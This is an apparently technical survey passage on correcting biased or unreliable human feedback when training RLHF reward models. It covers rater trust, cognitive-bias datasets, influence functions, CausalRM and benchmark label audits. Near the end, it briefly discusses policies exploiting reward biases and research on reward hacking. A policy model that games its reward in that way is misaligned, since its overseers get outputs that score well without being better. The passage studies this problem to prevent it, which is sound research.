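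Compared with standard training on both halves, the cautious rule roughly halved the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful responses and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Without the rule, the categorical model preferred harmful responses more often than the standard one did, so the distributions alone did not help. A version that describes each distribution by its mean and variance showed the same pattern, preferring harmful responses 30.5% of the time without the rule and 20.3% with it.

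Caution suits this problem because a harmful answer can do much more damage than an unhelpful one. The cautious rule would be a poor general way to combine tastes, since it would favour bland responses over ones that most people love and a few hate. The experiment only scored existing responses, so it does not show how a chatbot trained with the rule would behave.

Developers can also use the method to spot signs that something is missing from the data, because it estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses and how much from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation when the model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for both. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have good reason to check whether the raters had followed the same instructions.

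### Raters of unknown reliability

Developers usually do know which rater made each choice, even if they don't give that information to the reward model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use it to learn how far to trust each rater. In effect, they give every rater k a separate rationality parameter and allow it to be negative:

P(rater k picks A over B) = σ(trust of k · (r(A) − r(B)))

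A rater with negative trust tends to pick the worse option, like the perverse rater in the length example. The method estimates the rewards and trust values together. Filters such as RIME assess labels one at a time, but a developer who reverses a consistently wrong rater's answers can learn as much from them as from a consistently right rater's answers.

Comparisons that several raters share make it possible to measure their relative trust. Suppose three raters judge the same pair many times and pick A 73%, 62% and 27% of the time. The log odds are 1, 0.5 and −1. The reward gap is the same for all three, so their trust values must be in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : −1. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this works for a whole dataset if two conditions hold:

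- The comparisons made by raters with non-zero trust link all the options, directly or through other options.
- Shared comparisons between options of different value link all of these raters in the same way.

The data then determine the rewards and trust values up to a constant, a common scale and a common sign. The constant does not matter, and setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1 fixes the scale.

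The sign matters because it determines whether the third rater is choosing the worse option or the other two are. As before, reversing it everywhere leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so we cannot determine the sign by collecting more comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. Their method starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for every option, so the first training step follows the majority. Raters who agree with the resulting rewards then gain trust, and those who consistently disagree end up with negative trust. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed the right way in 200 simulated runs.

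| Raters | Start with all rewards at zero | Start with large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the model started from zero learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. The right direction and its reverse fit the data equally well, so the starting point determines which one the model learns.

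The simulated raters in these tests judged separate sets of clips. The proof does not cover this case, because it relies on shared comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues argue that using one reward model for all the raters still links their judgements, because learning from one rater's clips changes the predictions for another's. They don't claim that this makes the trust values identifiable. In tests on simulated robots where most raters were reliable and one rater's choices were reversed, the method trained better policies than several alternatives, including RIME.

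If most raters share a bias, such as favouring replies that agree with the user, the method will treat that preference as reliable. A single trust value also cannot describe someone who judges most things well but overrates long answers.

The model also assumes that all raters have the same preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the two groups disagree in the same way on every question. The method would give the minority negative trust and count their honest votes for B as further evidence for A, which is worse than ignoring them. Before reversing a rater's answers, a developer should therefore test that rater on questions with known answers, which someone who reverses labels would reliably get wrong.

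### What comparisons leave open about disagreement

An even split between two responses can mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that half the raters love a response the other half hates. A single score per response cannot distinguish these cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each response both a mean reward m and a spread s, the standard deviation of its reward across raters. If rewards follow a normal distribution, then

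P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the same model as the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning.

If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1, raters will choose A 76% of the time. They will do the same if A's mean is 2 and both spreads are 2. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the means, never changes the choice probabilities. It is therefore impossible to tell from comparisons alone whether the raters have mild preferences and mostly agree, or strong preferences and disagree a lot.

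Their solution is to add anchor questions, which ask about one response at a time. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Say the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of raters who answer yes to each, then

s = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = 0 + s · z₁

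If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is about 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

Existing preference datasets rarely include such questions, so Fang and colleagues created the labels from other reward models' scores or from language model judges. They report better reward models on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. But the formula requires the share of people who would call a response good, and one automated judge's score gives only a single yes or no. The learned spread may therefore partly reflect how the judge treats similar responses rather than how much people disagree.

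Anchor questions also do not remove a bias that raters share. If everyone overrates a long answer by 0.5, more people will call it acceptable and more will call it good, and the formula will return a mean 0.5 too high. A biased judge would have the same effect.

The result also depends on assuming a normal distribution, under which a response that wins 60% of comparisons must have the higher mean, whatever the spreads. The model therefore cannot describe a group in which 60% of raters prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 3, because A wins most comparisons but B has the higher average. Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to them by least squares recovers the average, provided everyone uses the rating scale the same way.

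## Cognitive biases planted in language-model training data

Most people share certain errors, whatever their tastes. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable. Psychologists call such consistent errors cognitive biases.

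In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues test whether RLHF can still find the right answers when most of the training labels contain errors caused by cognitive bias. They give each label its own β, the parameter that usually measures a rater's reliability, and lower it when a language model judges that the label is probably biased. The errors in these tests consistently favour the biased answer, whereas most simulated raters in robotics make errors that don't favour any particular behaviour.

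### Two datasets of biased answers

The smaller dataset, BRU, contains 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. A psychologist and a medical data expert helped develop it. The larger one, CogBias, has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social rather than a cognitive bias.

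The researchers reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one that a person with the bias would choose. BRU includes correct answers, and a language model picked the option that best matched the bias. CogBias includes a measure of how biased each option is, so they treated the least biased option as correct and paired it with the most biased.

No human annotators labelled these pairs. In the main test, each question appears four times in the training data, three times with the biased answer marked as preferred and once with the correct one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to answer A or B. They then measured how often Mistral-7B chose the correct answer on new questions.

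### Setting β for each label

For each label, a second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. On CogBias, θ is 0.4 and k is 30, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5.

D is a property of the answer the rater chose. A rater with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly should get a low D and keep a high β, even though most people get the question wrong.

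ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was the judge for BRU, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B was the judge for the much larger CogBias. The researchers showed Mistral both answers, asked which was more biased, and averaged the results over both orders. For some biases, Mistral tended to pick the less biased answer, so they used 20 annotated examples of each bias to identify those biases and reverse its scores on them.

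### When a lower β reverses the result

Let x be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. If the correct label has rationality β₁ and each of the three biased labels has β₂, the loss for one question is

−log σ(β₁ · x) − 3 · log σ(−β₂ · x)

At x = 0 the slope of this loss is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The loss is convex, so its minimum is at a positive x exactly when this slope is negative. The reward model therefore gives the correct answer the higher reward only if β₂ is less than a third of β₁. With five biased labels to one correct label, β₂ would have to be less than a fifth of β₁.

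With β = 1 for every label, the biased answer leads by log 3, or 1.1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, the correct answer leads by about 1.7. Any other fixed β only rescales the first result. At β = 0.1, for example, the biased answer leads by 11.

This use of β differs from its usual meaning. The Bradley–Terry model with a positive β never predicts that a rater will pick the worse answer more than half the time, so no single positive β can explain three biased choices out of four. Horter's method instead gives the two possible choices on the same question different values of β. The result is no longer a model of how someone chooses, because the probabilities of the two choices need not add up to 100%. In the example with a gap of 1.7, they are 82% for the correct answer and 46% for the biased one, a total of 128%. The method is better understood as a way of weighting labels by the judge's estimate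 of their reliability.

The CogBias judge assigns each of the two answers a probability of being the more biased one, and these sum to 100%. If the biased answer gets 60%, the correct one gets 40%. The table shows the results of three such splits on a single question.

| Judge's probability for the biased answer | β of biased labels | β of correct label | Favoured answer at 3:1 | Favoured answer at 5:1 |
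|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.047 | 0.047 | Biased | Biased |
| 52% | 0.027 | 0.083 | Correct | Biased |
| 60% | 0.002 | 0.5 | Correct | Correct |

With k = 30, a judge that only slightly favours the right verdict can outweigh three wrong labels, but one that favours the wrong verdict makes the result worse by discounting the one correct label.

### What training with the judged β achieved

On CogBias, the untrained model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the usual β = 1 reduced the rate to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels were correct. This happened because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. Training with the judged β raised the rate to 67.6%. The researchers also varied the number of biased labels.

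| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, judged β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These figures come from 2,900 test questions with ten answers to each, so sampling error is small. The method also worked on another model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% to 60.0% after training at the 3:1 ratio. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about half a percentage point after training on CogBias, but the change was not significant.

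The BRU results are much weaker evidence. Accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% with a fixed β, but the test set had only 21 questions. The 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Choosing at random between the correct answer and the biased one would also give about 50%.

Training on BRU improved the model's performance on 100 new questions from CogBias about anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. The trained model answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model, but it still chose the biased answer more often than the correct one.

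### How much of the improvement comes from the judge

Horter and colleagues compare their method with four fixed values of β and with a random value for each question. None of these could have worked at a 3:1 ratio of biased to unbiased labels, because when all four labels on a question have the same β, the three biased ones outweigh the fourth. Beating these alternatives shows that the judge's scores contain useful information, but not that the method makes good use of the labels.

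The paper omits a more demanding comparison, which would discard the simulated raters' labels and train on the judge's own verdicts. Every pair contains one correct answer and one biased answer, so identifying the more biased answer also identifies the wrong one. The CogBias judge did this correctly on 82.2% of the held-out validation pairs, while the trained model reached 67.6% on the test set. The difference was larger on BRU, where the judge scored 98.0% and the model 49.2%.

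These figures are not directly comparable, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts might not learn them perfectly. But the formula gives a reason to expect the simpler approach to do at least as well here. The method gets a question right only if β₂ is below a third of β₁, which requires the judge to give the biased answer the higher D. So, taking each question on its own, the judge's verdict is right whenever the weighted labels are. If the judge gives the biased answer only a slightly higher D, the verdict is still right but the weighted labels are wrong.

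The result at 1:1 fits this account. With equal numbers of labels on each side, the labels give no information about which answer is correct, so the outcome of every question depends on the judge. The trained model was then right 82.7% of the time, almost exactly the judge's accuracy. Adding more biased labels only lowered the model's accuracy.

Results for individual biases follow the same pattern. On all 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method beat training with β = 1 by over 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it gained one point or less. The model trained with β = 1 was right only 1.8% of the time overall, so its accuracy could hardly fall further. That makes the lack of further loss with a poor judge less reassuring than Horter and colleagues suggest. Training on those four biases probably left the model much worse than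 the untrained one.

The researchers also tested whether the method tolerates a noisier judge, by adding random errors to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, β still moved further in the right direction on pairs the judge got right than it moved in the wrong direction on the others, but they did not train any models on the altered scores. A shift in the right direction is also not enough at 3:1, where β has to differ by a factor of three.

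The paper's claim that the system learns without "privileged information about the bias" is too strong for CogBias. There are 580 annotated examples across 29 biases, and reversing the judge's scores requires knowing which bias each question tests. The researchers also chose k and θ by trying combinations on validation data with known answers. This is far less information than a full set of correct labels, but choices alone can't supply it. BRU didn't need its scores reversed, because ChatGPT was more than 93% accurate on every bias in it.

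A judge can also be biased. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) reviews evidence that language models acting as judges defer to majority opinion and supposed experts, and are influenced by an answer's position and length. Averaging over both answer orders deals with the position bias. But if a judge favors long answers as the raters do, it will give their biased labels a high β and leave the length bias uncorrected.

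Horter's approach could still be better than using the judge alone when human labels contain information the judge lacks. For example, if two answers differ in tone, the judge might find no bias in either, so β would stay near 1 and the rater's choice would stand. Neither dataset tests this, because every training pair contains a biased answer and a correct one. A useful test would mix such pairs with ordinary matters of taste and check whether the method removes the errors while keeping the preferences.

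### Discounting a label or reversing it

A positive β can reduce a biased label's influence but can't turn it into evidence for the other answer. If all the labels on a question favour the biased answer, the fitted reward will favour it too, however low β is. Horter's training data avoid this problem because they include a correct label for every question.

The alternative is to allow for reversal. Hosseini and colleagues do this for whole raters with negative trust values, and they also describe an older model from crowdsourced ranking, in which a rater reports their preference with probability q and its opposite otherwise:

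P(correct over biased) = q · σ(x) + (1 − q) · σ(−x)

Suppose raters choose the correct answer 25% of the time, as in Horter's data. The biased answer must then be ahead by 1.1 if q is 1, but the correct answer must be ahead by about 1.5 if q is 0.1. This model can explain why a majority chooses the worse answer, which a positive β cannot.

Reversing suspect labels would work well on CogBias wherever the judge is accurate, because rejecting one answer there means endorsing the other. It is riskier with real raters, who may choose a long answer because its content is better. Reversing that label would make a correct label wrong, while discounting it would only lose some information. The choice between reversing and discounting therefore depends on how often the labels the judge flags are actually biased.

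### Lower reliability on hard questions

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, earlier proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's answers are likely to match their true preferences. In this line of work, β depends on the difficulty of the question, which developers can estimate from a model's predictions or from signals such as how long the rater took. Lowering β on hard questions is a softer version of an existing remedy for unreliable raters, which is to ask them only questions they can easily answer.

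This can correct a bias if raters do better on easy questions. Suppose every pair contains a correct answer and a longer, incorrect one. On easy questions, raters choose the correct answer 88% of the time. On hard questions, they can't check the facts, so they choose the longer answer 73% of the time. If three quarters of the questions are hard, raters choose the correct answer in 42% of comparisons. A reward model that assigns the same gap to every pair will put the longer answer ahead by 0.3. With β = 0.1 on the hard questions and 1 on the easy ones, it will put the correct answer ahead by about 1.4.

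Singhal and colleagues report that their method produced models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than models from existing methods did when raters were likely to be unreliable. Horter and colleagues point out that this evaluation tested what the reward model rewards, such as facts or length, and not whether the adjustment reduces cognitive biases.

Horter and colleagues tried something similar on BRU, making β depend on the judge's estimate of how likely the question was to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the rater had chosen. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Basing β only on the chosen answer gave 54.6%, and basing it on both the question and the chosen answer gave 50.2%.

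They conclude that a β based only on the scenario is weak, but the test's design made that result almost inevitable. Every question had three biased labels to one correct label, so giving all four the same β left the biased majority in place. The reward model had no easier questions with mostly correct labels to learn from. The difficulty method assumes that such questions exist and that what the model learns from them carries over to hard ones. Both assumptions are plausible for factual accuracy but much less so for the Linda problem, where people err on a question that looks easy.

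### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Instead of estimating reliability in advance, a developer can fit the reward model first and then ask which labels pushed it in an unwanted direction. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this with a small set of trusted comparisons. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more:

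influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

A gradient measures how the loss changes with each model parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts one label's gradient into a change in the parameters. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

Suppose the trusted comparisons all favour short, helpful answers. A training label that favours a long answer may raise the weight the reward model gives to length. The extra weight would increase the loss on the trusted set, so the label gets a positive score and the method flags it.

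Calculating H exactly is infeasible for a large language model, so the researchers approximate it and compress the gradients, which reduces the storage for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels takes about 11 hours, but computing the scores then takes a minute and a half.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. They changed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response in one test, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response in another. The method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other methods that score each label. At the same false-alarm rate as GPT-4o, it also found more of the altered labels, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for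 sycophancy.

An 80% success rate at ranking still leaves many false alarms when altered labels are rare. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the altered labels would also flag about 12% of the others. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged labels would then be altered. Some of the apparent false alarms could be real labeling mistakes, though, because the original dataset already contained some bias.

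The researchers therefore also ran the method on the original labels. They had people check the 100 labels that looked most suspicious for length bias and compared these with 100 random labels.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The difference is too large to be chance, and it is some of the best evidence that a method tested on planted bias can also find errors in real data. It is weaker support for automatic correction, because reversing all 100 suspicious labels would fix 47 mistakes and create 38 new ones. The scores are better used to choose which labels to send back for checking. The paper's acknowledgements name two people who provided the survey labels, so the verdicts may reflect the opinions of very few checkers.

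The trusted set has the same role as the judge in Horter's method. Someone has to decide that a short, helpful answer should win, and the influence scores then identify the labels that conflict with that decision. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. When the comparisons came from a different dataset, the success rate for ranking fell to 62%.

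Min and colleagues also tried using influence scores to correct the rater. In a simulation, an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, judged responses by the same four scores (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but weighted them differently. They compared Bob's most helpful and most harmful labels to estimate how he should change his weights. Changing them raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, but raised the accuracy of the resulting reward model by only 2.2%. Real raters would probably also disagree about the scores themselves, and few could adjust their weights so precisely.

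### Reward models that ignore spurious features

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the reward model and keep the labels as they are. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The first, called causal, is meant to contain what determines the reward, and CausalRM predicts the reward from this part alone. The second is meant to hold spurious features, which correlate with the preferred response but do not make it better.

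During training, a separate predictor learns to predict the raters' choices from the spurious part. The method adjusts the representation to make this predictor fail, so that any information useful for predicting preferences has to go into the causal part. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can hold. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

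Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in hh-rlhf and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. They tested the reward models on pairs in which each response had a 30% chance of having the phrase, whether or not raters had preferred it. A standard reward model predicted 59.2% of choices correctly, 11.4 points lower than one trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM predicted 70.6% correctly, 1.7 points lower than without the phrase.

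This is a large improvement, though it isn't obvious why the method ignores the phrase. The phrase predicts the raters' choices very well in the training data, so keeping it in the causal part would help meet the training objective. The limits on information may explain much of the success. Removing them from both parts lowered accuracy to 46.0%, a much larger drop than removing any other component caused.

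The "sycophantic artefact" is a fixed phrase that has nothing to do with whether a response agrees with the user. Recognising agreement would be harder than detecting this phrase.

Results on mathematics are easier to interpret because the correct answer is known. Replacing the final answer in a correct solution with a wrong one lowered the score CausalRM gave 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. CausalRM's average score also varied much less with solution length. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems similar to the training data, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with a standard reward model.

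### What the identifiability theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove that the causal part is identifiable under certain conditions. The theorem concerns data from several environments, such as websites whose users write answers of different lengths. It assumes that the causal and spurious features together determine the representation, and that both can be recovered from it. It also requires the following:

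- The environments differ only in their spurious features, and differ enough that any event involving those features is more likely in some environments than in others.
- The learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment.
- The learned part contains everything needed to predict the label, and the true causal features contain nothing superfluous.
- Once the causal features are known, the spurious ones do not affect the label.

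The learned part can depend only on the causal features, because if it depended on length, some of its values would be more common in one environment than in another, which the second condition forbids. It must also give different sets of causal features different values. Otherwise it would be a shorter summary that still predicted the label, which contradicts the assumption that the true features contain nothing superfluous. The learned part is therefore the true causal part, encoded differently.

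The theorem does not prove that CausalRM finds such a representation. CausalRM's training objective has no term that compares environments, so it does not directly enforce the second condition.

The last condition is the most serious limitation for correcting biased feedback. Suppose a rater compares two answers with the same content and prefers the longer one 73% of the time because it is longer. Length then affects the label even when everything else about the answers is known, so it is a causal feature by the theorem's definition. A method that worked perfectly would keep it.

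The theorem does cover features that only correlate with what raters want. If raters reward truth and most users are right, agreement with the user will predict the raters' choices without causing them. That correlation would weaken in an environment where users are often wrong, so comparing environments could show that agreement isn't the cause. But if raters reward agreement because they enjoy it, they will do so in every environment, and the comparison won't reveal the bias.

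Yang and colleagues compare CausalRM with older methods that require the developer to name the feature to ignore, such as length. CausalRM was less sensitive to length than these methods, even though length was not specified as a feature to ignore. Yang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because developers can't anticipate every spurious feature. However, when a bias directly drives raters' choices, naming the feature supplies the missing assumption that it has no value in itself.

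## How to compare methods with deliberately biased feedback

Researchers who plant a bias in the training labels to compare ways of correcting it can reach the wrong conclusion if they score the results on test labels with the same bias. Suppose the bias and the true preferences favour different responses on 30% of the test pairs, and the test labels follow the bias on all of them. A perfect reward model scores 70%, while one that copies the bias scores 100%. A method that recovers the true preference on half of those pairs scores 85%, so a method scores lower the more pairs it corrects.

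The fault remains when the labels follow the bias only some of the time. If they follow it on a share f of the conflicting pairs, the perfect model scores 1 − 0.3f and the copy scores 0.7 + 0.3f, so the copy scores higher whenever f is above one half. At f = 0.6, the copy scores 88% and the perfect model scores 82%. A larger test set would only make that ranking more certain.

### Where benchmark labels come from

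Some reward model benchmarks are more exposed to this fault than others. One part of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, uses 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena as labels. In the Chatbot Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, voters strongly favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims, so a reward model without that bias could lose points on this part. The other part avoids the problem by using 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as exam questions, mathematics and code. Researchers still use both parts, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

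*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids preference votes because they are subjective. On most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. The method for determining the right response depends on the subject.

| Subject | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree on whether the response is accurate |
| Precise instructions | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
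| Mathematics | A majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, and people check the results |
| Focus | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers |

None of these labels records which response people liked better, but the factuality labels could contain a bias that the two models share. Suppose each model misjudges 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong, compared with 10% if they make the same errors.

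*LegalRewardBench* (2026) has a similar weakness. An automatic annotator labeled its 1,331 pairs using a rubric. Human checkers reviewed 5% of the pairs, or about 67, and agreed with the labels about 80% of the time. This check could not have revealed a bias that the checkers and the annotator share.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. They gave 20,986 questions to 114 models and estimated each model's general ability. For each question, they compared how well the results fitted two assumptions: that extremely able models would always match the official label, or that they never would. The second fitted better on 874 questions. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

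This method would miss a bias that the models share. If capable models rate long answers higher because people do, their judgments will match a label that wrongly favours the longer answer. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they cannot rule out such biases.

Land and Bikel also found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, matched the official label on 78% of the flagged preference questions, compared with 38% for other reward models. This model also ranks first in Malik and colleagues' results table. It may have seen the benchmark's sources in training, or its developers may have optimised it for such benchmarks, but Land and Bikel stress that their evidence proves neither. In either case, a reward model scores higher when it reproduces wrong labels.

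RM-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, comes closer to testing for bias. It gives each prompt three good responses and three worse ones, in different styles. In the hardest chat questions, a deliberately concise good response is paired with a detailed one that contains an inserted error. The audit flagged 32% of those questions. Land and Bikel explain that brevity can hurt the concise response more than the error hurts the detailed one. RM-Bench relies on the normative assumption that style does not affect which response is better, and this seems to fail on many of its questions.

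Removing differences in style is safer, but the test can then miss a reward model's style biases. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length. This measures accuracy fairly, but a reward model with a strong length bias could score as well as one without it.

### An audit that took human choices as the truth

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *SEAL*, an audit published at the AAAI conference. They treated the human choices in all 160,800 pairs of hh-rlhf as correct and tested an open reward model that had trained on them. It agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for an earlier version that had not trained on hh-rlhf. They call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". (The paper's abstract ties this figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the humans, but the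 analysis calculates it over the whole dataset.)

As a second opinion, they had GPT-4 Turbo rate how helpful and harmless each response was, and it rated the two responses the same in 73% of pairs. This suggests that many of these disagreements are not failures. It also means that the last column below can only refer to pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated one response higher.

| Reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
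|---|---|---|
| Matched the human both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

On the pairs where the reward model never matched the human, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about two times in three. Some of these could be human errors that the reward model avoided. But GPT-4 Turbo can also be wrong, and the two models might share a preference that people lack. Revel and colleagues also think that part of the disagreement comes from pairs too similar to tell apart.

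The 26% therefore measures how badly the reward model predicts these raters' preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that hh-rlhf's raters favor responses that agree with the user, so a reward model that avoided this bias would appear more "resistant".

Another of the audit's tests depends less on whose judgments were right. The researchers had a language model change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the humans fell by 3 percentage points. If the meaning did stay the same, the reward model was responding to style.

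### Fixing the truth and planting the bias

Experimenters who set the true reward themselves avoid this uncertainty. The following protocol is a synthesis of earlier designs and not an established standard.

*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simple setup that keeps the true reward fixed while varying the bias. Each response has 20 numerical features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them with randomly drawn weights. A biased teacher uses the same weights plus a random vector of magnitude μ, so its judgements move further from the true reward as μ rises.

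Experimenters should report how many labels each setting reverses, because the size of a setting can be misleading. The true weight vector in *ABC-Align* typically has length √20, or about 4.5, so a teacher with μ = 1 reverses only about 7% of pairs, and one with μ = 4.5 reverses about a quarter. The paper also describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous because of random noise, but under its stated settings, the noise would change only about 2.5% of labels.

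A smaller design is enough to work through the rest of the protocol. Each answer is either clear or muddled, and either brief or detailed. Clarity is worth 1 and detail is worth nothing. Simulated raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, but add b to the reward of any detailed answer. Every pair has one clear answer and one muddled one, and there are three kinds of pair:

- clean pairs (40%), in which both answers are equally detailed;
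- aligned pairs (30%), in which the clear answer is also the detailed one;
- conflict pairs (30%), in which the clear answer is brief and the muddled one is detailed.

With unlimited data, standard training gives clarity a weight of 1 and detail a weight of b. The table shows what happens as the bias grows.

| Bias b | Raters who pick the clear answer on conflict pairs | Wrong labels overall | Conflict pairs the standard reward model ranks correctly |
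|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | All |
| 0.5 | 62% | 28% | All |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | Tie |
| 1.5 | 38% | 32% | None |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | None |

Testing only at b = 0.5 would suggest that the standard method needs no correction, and testing only at b = 1.5 would suggest that it always fails on conflict pairs. The b = 0 row is also needed, because a method that subtracts 1.5 from every detailed answer ranks every pair correctly at b = 1.5 but ranks every aligned pair wrongly when the raters are unbiased. This method gets all the pairs right only if b is between 0.5 and 2.5.

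As in the control tasks, the overall share of wrong labels is a poor measure of the harm bias does. A bias of b = 1.5 raises that share only from 27% to 32%, because the bias also makes raters more accurate on aligned pairs. Randomly reversing 10% of unbiased labels would give the same 32%, but with enough data the reward model would still rank every pair correctly.

Comparisons should therefore cover several kinds of error, each at rising strengths.

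| Kind of error | What the simulated rater does | What the experimenter raises |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reverses some choices | The chance of a reversal |
| Linked to a feature | Adds b to detailed answers | b |
| Dependent on belief | Adds b to answers that agree with a belief the experimenter assigned | b, or the share of false beliefs |
| Specific to some raters | Adds b only if it belongs to a biased group | The size of the group |

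The last kind can do damage even when biased raters are a minority. If their b is 3 and everyone else's is 0, the muddled answer gets most of the choices on conflict pairs once 38% of raters are biased.

A method that is robust to one kind of error may not be robust to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models' benchmark scores stayed stable after training on systematically shifted labels, and that random noise did more harm. In the small design, by contrast, only the consistent bias reverses any rankings.

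Language-model experiments can add bias deliberately in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus of adjustable size to a judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The paper tests four biases one at a time. It calls the original score "unbiased", meaning only that it has no added bonus, so the first judge may still be biased.

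Experimenters should also plant two biases together and correct only one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards other biases. For example, if a method removes the reward for length, the policy might exploit the reward for confident wording instead. A test that planted only the length bias would not show this.

### The same outside information for every method

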